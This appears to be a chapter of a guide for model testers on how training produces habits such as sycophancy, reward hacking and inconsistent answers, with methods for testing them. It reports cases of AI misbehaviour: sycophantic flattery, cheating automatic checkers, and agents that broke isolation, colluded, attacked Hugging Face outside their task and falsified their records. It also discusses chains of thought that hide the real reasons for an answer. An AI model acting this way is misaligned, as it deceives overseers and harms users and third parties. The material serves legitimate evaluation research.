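OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that came from a reward for style. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look alarming at the time, but it was even bigger with GPT-5.4.

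The words were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained some of the quirkiness, but not why it grew from model to model. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with either word higher.

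OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the favored word rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The same weights produce answers with and without the prompt, so a word favored under one personality can also appear under others.

Training on the model's own output can then reinforce the habit. Answers that mention creatures score well, so the model writes more of them. Some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the creature words even more likely. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

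OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered training data containing the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction OpenAI added for Codex, which banned talk of these or any other animals or creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request.

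The evidence that the reward favored creature words is strong because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. The feedback loop is less certain. GPT-5.5's behavior fits it, but OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reused examples to see whether the mentions of goblins disappeared.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the classic evidence that human ratings encourage sycophancy, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A simple formula based on these features was 71.3% accurate at predicting which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred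 by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions. The preference model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

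In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

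Some expert testers had thought the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because its standard evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked it. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. The trial was poorly suited to finding the problem, since it relied largely on users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

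Newer measurements suggest that human ratings explain less of the problem than many researchers assumed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. In the table, "gives in" means the model abandons a right answer when the user objects, and "shares opinion" means it sides with the user's stated views (50% would be neutral). "Flatters" combines several measures of uncritical or evasive replies to people describing personal problems. All figures are percentages.

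| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Gives in | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Gives in | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Shares opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Shares opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
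| Flatters | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Flatters | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Flatters | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After SFT, which used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, the models had at least 92% of the score they would have after preference training. SFT's effect varied across the three tests. It made all three models more flattering than their base models but less likely to give in to objections.

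These results are consistent with the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, which predicts that preference training will reduce sycophancy wherever the reward favors corrections. The three models were trained with DPO or a variant of it, so the experiment doesn't cover classic RLHF. Yang and colleagues also point out that models that had gone through preference training generated much of the SFT data. Human ratings may therefore have shaped the three models indirectly, through copied answers, just as OpenAI's reward for a nerdy style may have reached GPT-5.5.

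Agreement isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human preferences and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. People preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The difference was often largest where the user was right. For false moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they like better, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values. So a tester can't assume that all human feedback favors flattery.

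When a language model does the grading, its instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with graders that emphasized either one of 20 such values or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies graded on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those graded on the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. The final gap was still small, even though the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in either direction.

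Sycophancy also depends on what else is in the prompt. In the same study, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 commercial and open models. Placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Tests that omit the profiles or memories a product normally adds could therefore underestimate sycophancy.

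### Why answers become less varied

The formula for the trained model's probabilities also predicts a loss of variety. As k grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answer, even if others score nearly as well. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that if training only maximizes reward, putting all the probability on one answer is an optimal solution. A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

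*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a measurement in which base models had about 12 plausible ways to continue at each step and post-trained models had about 1.2. Over five steps, that would give a base model roughly 250,000 possible continuations and a post-trained model two or three.

Raters add to the loss of variety by favoring conventional answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. But the paper also found that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers either more or less varied than the target text, depending on the model and data. Reduced variety is therefore a more reliable prediction for training on rewards than for post-training in general.

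### Passing the check without doing the task

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, so the score doesn't depend on human preferences. But the program can check only what its developer thought to include, so a model can score well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. For example, if a coding task has three test cases, a model can pass by writing a program that just returns the three expected outputs.

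Very hard tasks make a model more likely to learn to cheat. If a task has no solution, only cheating can earn a reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem it can't solve. Seven are honest and earn 0, and one tricks the checker and earns 1. The average reward is 0.125, so the trick gets an advantage (its reward minus the average) of +0.875, and each honest attempt gets −0.125. Training then makes the trick more probable, along with any reasoning that led to it.

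A rewarded trick may also affect behavior on other tasks. Mentions of goblins spread to conversations in which OpenAI had never rewarded them, and supervised fine-tuning on insecure code alone can make a model misbehave in many other contexts. Rewarding thousands of different tricks could similarly make a model more willing to cheat in general, because that one change would raise its score on all of those tasks. Whether this happens should depend on how often the checker accepts tricks and on what else the model trains on.

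In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

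METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They were trying to satisfy this check, which, as far as METR could tell, the scorer didn't perform.

This behavior looks like reward hacking, but it occurred in an evaluation, and METR didn't investigate which part of training had caused it. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyze the huge volume of records. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The incident shows how far some models will go to pass a test, but we can't infer from it how often released models would do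 the same.

### Does the chain of thought give the real reasons?

METR's account of the agents' motive relies partly on their chains of thought, but the reward doesn't ensure that these reflect what drives a model's behavior. If a program checks only the final result, training reinforces the whole chain of thought in a successful attempt, including any stated reason that had nothing to do with the success.

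In experiments by He and colleagues, models did far worse without their chains of thought but about as well as usual when the sentences in those chains were shuffled. A chain can therefore be essential to an answer without accurately explaining it.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about cheating, and some joined the attack even though they had recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their task. This is good evidence that reading chains of thought can expose misbehavior. It doesn't show how often a model misbehaves without writing about it, because METR studied only agents that had used the message board. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR checked contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale.

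To check whether a chain of thought leaves out reasons, a tester can use the kind of prompt that Sharma and colleagues used. The tester asks a question twice, once alone and once with a remark such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". If the remark reliably changes the model's answer to X but the chain of thought never mentions it, the chain has left out a cause of the answer.

Training against bad reasoning could make such omissions more common. If a developer penalizes every chain of thought that mentions cheating, a model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. This supports OpenAI's decision not to supervise gpt-oss's chain of thought directly.

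### Which habits could a tester have predicted?

Loss of variety is the easiest habit to predict, because it follows from maximizing almost any reward. A tester can also predict the kinds of reward hacking by reading the checking program and looking for results that would pass without solving the task. But nothing in a scorer would have led a tester to expect hundreds of agents to cooperate in attacking another company.

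A description of the reward would not have helped predict the goblins, because a request for playful language doesn't mention creatures. But the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, so OpenAI could have found the bias before training by comparing the scores of similar answers with and without unusual words. This test requires someone to think of the right words or use a tool that searches for them.

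Sycophancy is harder to predict. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, most of it arose outside preference training, so a tester who looked only at the preference data would have misjudged its source. The largest increase late in training was in Olmo 3's tendency to share the user's opinion, which rose by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stage that should have least to do with pleasing anyone. One possible explanation is that another language model scored some of the answers at this stage, as one did for Olmo 3 Think, and gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

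## Why does the same question get different answers?

The same question can get different answers even though a model's weights stay fixed after training. The sampling program may have drawn a different token, rounding may have changed the network's output, the provider may be running the model incorrectly, or the user may have written the question differently. A tester needs to know which of these happened, because lowering the temperature, for example, won't fix a wrong chat template.

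### The random draw

In the ferry example, the sampling program divided the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. The table adds a lower temperature and the chance that two separate runs pick the same token.

| Temperature | "noon" | "six" | "dawn" | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 32% | 15% | 40% |
| 1 | 69% | 25% | 6% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.6% | 78% |
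| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.001% | 98.7% |

Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them. At temperature 0.2, for example, the gap between "noon" and "six" grows from 1 to 5. "Noon" still ranks above "six", so if the ferry leaves at six, lowering the temperature makes the model wrong more often.

Even at 0.2, two answers that each contain 100 choices like this one would match completely only 26% of the time. Most tokens in a real answer are easier to predict than a departure time, but a single difference is enough to make two answers diverge, because it affects everything the model writes afterwards. If a model begins with "No" instead of "Yes", it will most likely go on to argue for "No".

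### Why temperature zero isn't enough

A language model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the token with the highest logit and every run should give the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment that gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

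All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". At least 72 of the 80 distinct answers therefore included Queens and differed from one another only after that point.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. As a result, the order of a sum can change its result:

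(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any of the digits the computer keeps for 10²⁰, so it disappears. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

In one test, a graphics processor gave a different result when it multiplied one row of a matrix alone than when it multiplied that row together with 2,047 others. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. This counts against the popular explanation that answers vary because the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results in that order.

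Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each core can compute a complete sum on its own. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial results. The order of addition therefore depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. As a result, the number of other requests can change a user's answer, even though the text of those requests doesn't enter it.

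The rounding differences are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when two logits are nearly equal. Near-ties are common in long answers, partly because many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. To compute attention over 1,000 tokens, for example, the usual software might split them into four parts of 250, or into more or fewer parts, depending on the load. The new version always uses parts of 256 tokens, with the remaining 232 in the last one. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

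The fix takes extra time. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, another program for running models.

Rounding can also disrupt reinforcement learning. The software that generates a model's attempts often rounds differently from the software that updates its weights, so the model in effect trains on the attempts of a slightly different model. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training, but training went smoothly when the researchers corrected for the mismatch or made the two calculations identical.

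### How the service can change the model

Rounding may have larger effects in a mixture of experts. gpt-oss-120b's router picks the four experts with the highest scores, so if the fourth and fifth are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one processes the token. Qwen3-235B is also a mixture of experts, so this may have caused some of the 80 answers, but the experiment didn't test for it.

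Many providers and users also store the weights at reduced precision, which is called quantization. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If these are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. This rounding is the same in every run, so it doesn't make one copy of a model vary in its answers. But the same model may give consistently different answers at two companies that store it at different precision.

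*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported on GitHub before late April 2025. Most were crashes, but 239 involved faulty behavior, usually bad output such as meaningless or repetitive text. The most common causes of these 239 were incompatible software (67), wrong settings (63), faulty handling of text and tokens (41), and quantization or other numerical problems (35).

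Of the 705 reports, 37 came from mishandled special tokens, including those in chat templates. These faults are easy to miss because the program usually keeps running. The network processes whatever tokens it receives, even if the marker for the end of the user's turn is missing. The study probably undercounts these faults, since a user has to notice that an answer is wrong before reporting it.

Commercial services have similar problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

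- **Requests sent to the wrong servers.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a context window of 1 million tokens. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. A user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had much worse results than others.
- **Corrupted probabilities.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
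- **A missing top token.** A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

These causes can interact, as they did with the missing token. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Two steps that should have agreed on the top token were calculating at different precision, one in 16 bits and the other in 32. Anthropic added a workaround, which also hid the faulty shortcut. In August 2025, Anthropic removed the workaround because a new version of the code seemed to solve the precision problem, and this exposed the shortcut.

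Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The batching effect is compatible with that claim because it changes answers without generally making them worse.

### Wording, format and the order of options

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied formatting details such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". With ten formats per task, the median difference in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest difference, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

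Newer models still have this problem. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups, always at temperature zero. Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%. The table shows the percentage of questions a model got right in the standard setup, and the percentage it still got right in every variant when only one feature changed.

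| Model | Standard setup | All 6 option orders | All 4 formats | All 3 scoring setups | All 26 setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 88 | 80 | 41 | 21 | 4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 66 | 53 | 47 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 43 | 39 | 36 | 16 |
| Average of 12 models | 75 | 60 | 40 | 31 | 11 |

Changing the scoring setup lowered scores the most. In the standard setup, the model writes the label of its answer. In the other two, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option, adjusts for length, and picks the highest. Some researchers would consider this a poor way to test a chatbot, and the low scores partly reflect that choice. But even when the models wrote their answers, labeling the options with digits instead of letters moved Qwen3 14B ahead of Gemma 4 31B in all six option orders.

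Some answers are counted as wrong because the grading program can't read them. Mehta's *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four older models with five ways of requesting an answer. The choice changed average accuracy by 76 points for Phi-4 but by only 2 for Qwen2.5 72B. When the prompt demanded strict JSON, a data format, Phi-4 usually began its answer with a code-block marker, which the prompt had forbidden. The program could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's answers and counted the rest as wrong. This is a real problem for a company whose software needs valid JSON, but the score is a poor measure of what Phi-4 knows. Parupudi's results don't separate unreadable answers from wrong ones.

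In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) isolated the effect of option order. They rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position, then counted the questions on which a model's choice changed at least once. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, this happened on 20% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. On easier school science questions, the figures were 6%, 8% and 30%.

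These changes don't always come from a preference for one position. When Hanna and Feng told Llama to reason before answering, its accuracy depended much less on where the right answer was listed, but its choice still changed on 53% of the MMLU questions. Reasoning reduced GPT-4.1 mini's rate of changed answers more, by about 7 percentage points.

Prompt format can also affect the answers of larger recent models. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in a legal classification task when the prompt included solved examples. Without the examples, it answered "yes" to 45.5%, close to the correct share of about half, and got 143 of 154 questions right. This is one task, and the researchers were comparing GPT-5.4 with their own system. The other recent results come from small or open models, so they don't show how large the effect typically is in the flagship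 models of 2026.

Several mechanisms probably contribute. A different format produces different tokens, fine-tuning can attach behavior to accidental cues, and the causal mask gives earlier options more influence.

### Telling the causes apart

Comparing one run of each wording can make a model seem sensitive to wording when it isn't. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, however the user words it. Two single runs will then disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and a tester could easily blame the wording. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes between rerunning an identical prompt, which tests repeatability, and changing the wording or the order of the answers, which tests robustness.

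A tester can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time:

1. Send exactly the same prompt many times at the product's normal temperature, each time in a new conversation, and record how often each answer appears.
2. Repeat this at temperature zero. Any variation that disappears came from sampling.
3. If answers still vary, run an open model with software that fixes the order of addition. If they now match, batching was the cause.
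4. Keep the prompt and temperature fixed and compare providers, or full-precision and quantized weights. Check the exact token numbers against the developer's chat template. A consistent difference points to the service.
5. Return to the original setup and change only the wording, format or option order, with as many runs as before. If "yes" appears in 18 of 20 runs with one wording and 4 of 20 with another, the wording matters. With 18 and 17, there is no sign that it does.

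Outsiders can't complete steps 3 and 4 for a closed model, because they don't control the server. They can rerun a fixed set of prompts at different times, but a change in the answers might come from a fault, an update or the server's load. The same uncertainty affects Hanna and Feng's figures for commercial models, since some answers might have changed even if the options had stayed in the same order.

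### When variation is harmless

Variation is harmless if every answer would serve the user equally well. Queens is part of New York City, so "Queens" and "New York City" are both correct answers to where Feynman was born. Someone who asks for ten slogans wants them to differ. Variation matters when the answers would lead to different actions, such as approving or rejecting the same insurance claim.

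Variation can be useful as a sign that a model's answers are unreliable, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested relies on such disagreements. Making the model repeat a single date would remove the sign without making the date correct.

Testers shouldn't run every test at temperature zero. If a model gives a dangerous answer 6% of the time at the product's normal temperature, tests at temperature zero may never produce it.

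## How does a tester turn this knowledge into a test plan?

Repeated runs show whether a difference between a model's results on two prompts is real, but a tester can't compare every pair of prompts. Knowing how a developer built the model helps the tester choose the comparisons most likely to reveal a failure. The following procedure also shows when the reasoning behind a chosen comparison was wrong.

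1. **Collect what the developer has published.** This includes the tokenizer, the configuration file (number of layers, attention windows, context length), the chat template, the model card and any description of the training data. List what has changed since the last version, because old results may no longer hold. A new tokenizer, for example, has different under-trained tokens.
2. **Write down a prediction and its mechanism.** State which prompts should fail, why they should fail and what result would count against the explanation.
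3. **Build matched prompts.** The two versions should differ only in the suspected cause. Add a control, a comparison in which the mechanism predicts a different result.
4. **Fix the measure and the number of prompts.** Decide how to grade answers, which system prompt, tools and reasoning setting to use, and how large a difference would matter to users.
5. **Run the test, then revise.** Keep a record of failed predictions. Test any new explanation on new prompts, because it will naturally fit the results that suggested it.

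The table gives a starting point for each main component and training stage.

| Component or stage | Predicted failure | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Can't repeat certain strings | Ask for under-trained tokens | Common tokens of similar length |
| Attention and position encoding | Misses a fact in a long prompt | Move the fact and add similar passages | Only the relevant passage |
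| Number of layers | Fails at long chains of steps without a chain of thought | Add steps that depend on each other | Add steps that don't |
| Pretraining objective | Does worse on rare tasks | Pair a common task with a rare one | A similar pair of equally common tasks |
| Facts in pretraining text | Invents details | Ask for obscure facts about familiar people | Often-repeated facts about them |
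| Repeated training text | Recites passages | Give the opening and sample many times | Similar text from after the cutoff |
| Chat template | Obeys instructions in documents | Plant a harmless instruction in a web page | The same instruction from the user |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reacts to accidental cues | Add the format of one training set | The same change on a model with other training data |
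| Preference training | Endorses users' mistakes | Add a wrong opinion to the question | Add a right one |
| Verifiable rewards | Cheats the checker | Give tasks that nobody can solve honestly | Similar tasks with a solution |
| Sampling and serving | Contradicts itself | Repeat an identical prompt | The same prompt at temperature zero |

### A worked example

GPT-4 was much better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Suppose a tester wants to know whether Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct has the same weakness. The Olmo team published its training data, so the tester can count how often each task occurs. The count should include the post-training data, because thousands of reverse-sorting exercises there could remove the weakness.

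If alphabetical order turns out to be far more common than reverse alphabetical order, the tester might write down a prediction that the model, without tools, will sort fewer lists correctly in reverse because it has trained on fewer examples of it. Sorting numbers is the control, as in the GPT-4 study, provided that ascending and descending order are about equally common in the data.

The tester tries a few lists to find a suitable length, since a model that gets nearly everything right or wrong leaves no room for a difference. The real test uses new lists. Suppose the model sorts 90% correctly in the common order and 80% in the rare one. For two separate sets of prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about

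1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of prompts in each set. The factor 1.96 gives a range that would include the true difference in about 95% of such experiments. With 200 prompts of each kind, the difference is 10 ± 7 percentage points, so there is probably a real gap, though it may be small. With 50 of each, it is 10 ± 14, which settles nothing. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

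Asking for the same lists in both orders usually narrows the margin of error, because some lists are hard in either order. If 24 of 200 lists fail only in reverse and 4 fail only in the usual order, the difference is still 10 points, but the margin shrinks to about 5 points. Using 200 different lists is better than running ten lists 20 times each, because the result would depend too much on those ten.

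Adding the control means the test needs more prompts. If the model scores 88% on ascending numbers and 86% on descending ones, the gap for words is 8 points larger than the gap for numbers. But with 200 separate prompts in each of the four sets, the margin of error on that difference is almost 10 points. The tester would have good evidence that the model is worse at sorting words in reverse, but not that frequency is the reason. With 800 prompts in each set, the margin would be about 5 points.

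Running many tests also produces false alarms. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest fix, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result must have less than a 0.25% chance of arising by luck. The 10-point gap on 200 separate prompts of each kind has about a 0.5% chance of arising by luck, so it would pass as a single planned test but fail as one of 20. A tester can instead use a first round to find possible differences, then retest only those on new prompts, correcting for the number of retests.

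If the gap in accuracy doesn't appear, the mechanism may still affect the model. o1 was equally accurate on a common and a rare acronym task but used far more tokens on the rare one, so the tester should also compare how many tokens the model uses.

### Forecasting misalignment from training data

Murray and colleagues traced failures to training data after the failures had appeared, whereas Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict failures before training. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy and excessive refusal. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular failure more common.

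Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one failure in one field, such as overconfident financial forecasts or refusals to answer harmless history questions. The researchers kept only examples that an AI safety monitor failed to flag. Six more contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real post-training collections, and most have flawed examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

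To measure the effect of training, the team gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, before and after fine-tuning. Each question had four options, one of them misaligned, and the models answered it 20 times. A failure counted as having emerged if the model chose the misaligned options significantly more often than before and the increase exceeded the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning. Without the second condition, an increase of only half a percentage point could have counted.

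The final test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which the team had used to fit its forecasting method. The failure emerged in 22% of the 426 test cases. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher forecast to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% and 40% to two cases where the failure emerged, and 50% and 20% to two where it didn't. It ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

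| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to be fine-tuned | 0.45 |
| 17 frontier models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.68 |
| How often each failure emerged in other training runs | 0.71 |
| Three frontier models, shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| The team's decomposed method | 0.80 |

The decomposed method splits the forecast into four numbers. The first, α, is how often the failure emerged in other training runs. For the second, γ, one language model examines the dataset and writes a short report, and another uses the report to score how coherently the data pushes a model toward the failure. The third, B, is the dataset's highest such score for any failure mode. The fourth, b, is how often the target model chose the misaligned options before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues fitted this formula to the earlier training runs:

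probability = σ(−1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b)

Each number is in standard deviations above or below its average, and σ again converts the total into a probability. A case with average values gets a forecast of 12%. If γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 48%. γ and B are nearly the same score, and the method works just as well without γ, so the minus sign before γ doesn't mean that data pushing toward a failure makes it less likely.

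The large weight on B fits the research on emergent misalignment. A dataset that pushes a model strongly toward any one failure may also make the others more likely.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an AUROC of 0.785 when the prompt included the same four numbers, so it could rank the cases almost as well without the formula. But its probabilities were poor. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. The model scored 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula and about 0.17 for forecasting 22% every time.

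The base rate α alone scores 0.71, better than any frontier model asked directly, but it is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer decide which of two datasets is more likely to cause sycophancy. For comparisons within one failure mode, reading the data raised AUROC from 0.70 to about 0.80. Only b depends on the model, so the method mostly rates datasets and would be of little use for deciding which of two models a dataset will harm more.

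Multiple-choice answers are also only a proxy for behavior in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove 244 of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training set. Four models fine-tuned on the rest chose fewer misaligned options than models trained on the full set, but for GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random worked better. An AI auditor then held conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1 and rated its behavior from 1 (harmless) to 10. The average was 2.95 after training on the full set and 2.91 after filtering, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiments also covered only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, so they don't show whether the effects of reinforcement learning can be forecast.

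### When the training data is secret

An outsider can't use this method on most commercial models. *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (The AI Downside, 2026) notes that model cards usually omit the training data. It also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave ten major developers an average score of 37 out of 100 in 2023.

A tester can use public web text to estimate how common a task is in the training data, or study an open model from the same company, as the analyst of GPT-5's tokens did. But if a prediction fails, the tester can't tell whether the mechanism or the guess about the data was wrong. McCoy and colleagues had this problem when GPT-4 did better on two ciphers that were rarer in their sample of the web.

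Some outside evaluators are getting more access. In November 2026, the research organization Transluce announced a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at OpenAI and review the company's internal alignment tests. Transluce did not announce any access to the training data.

### When a model recognizes the test

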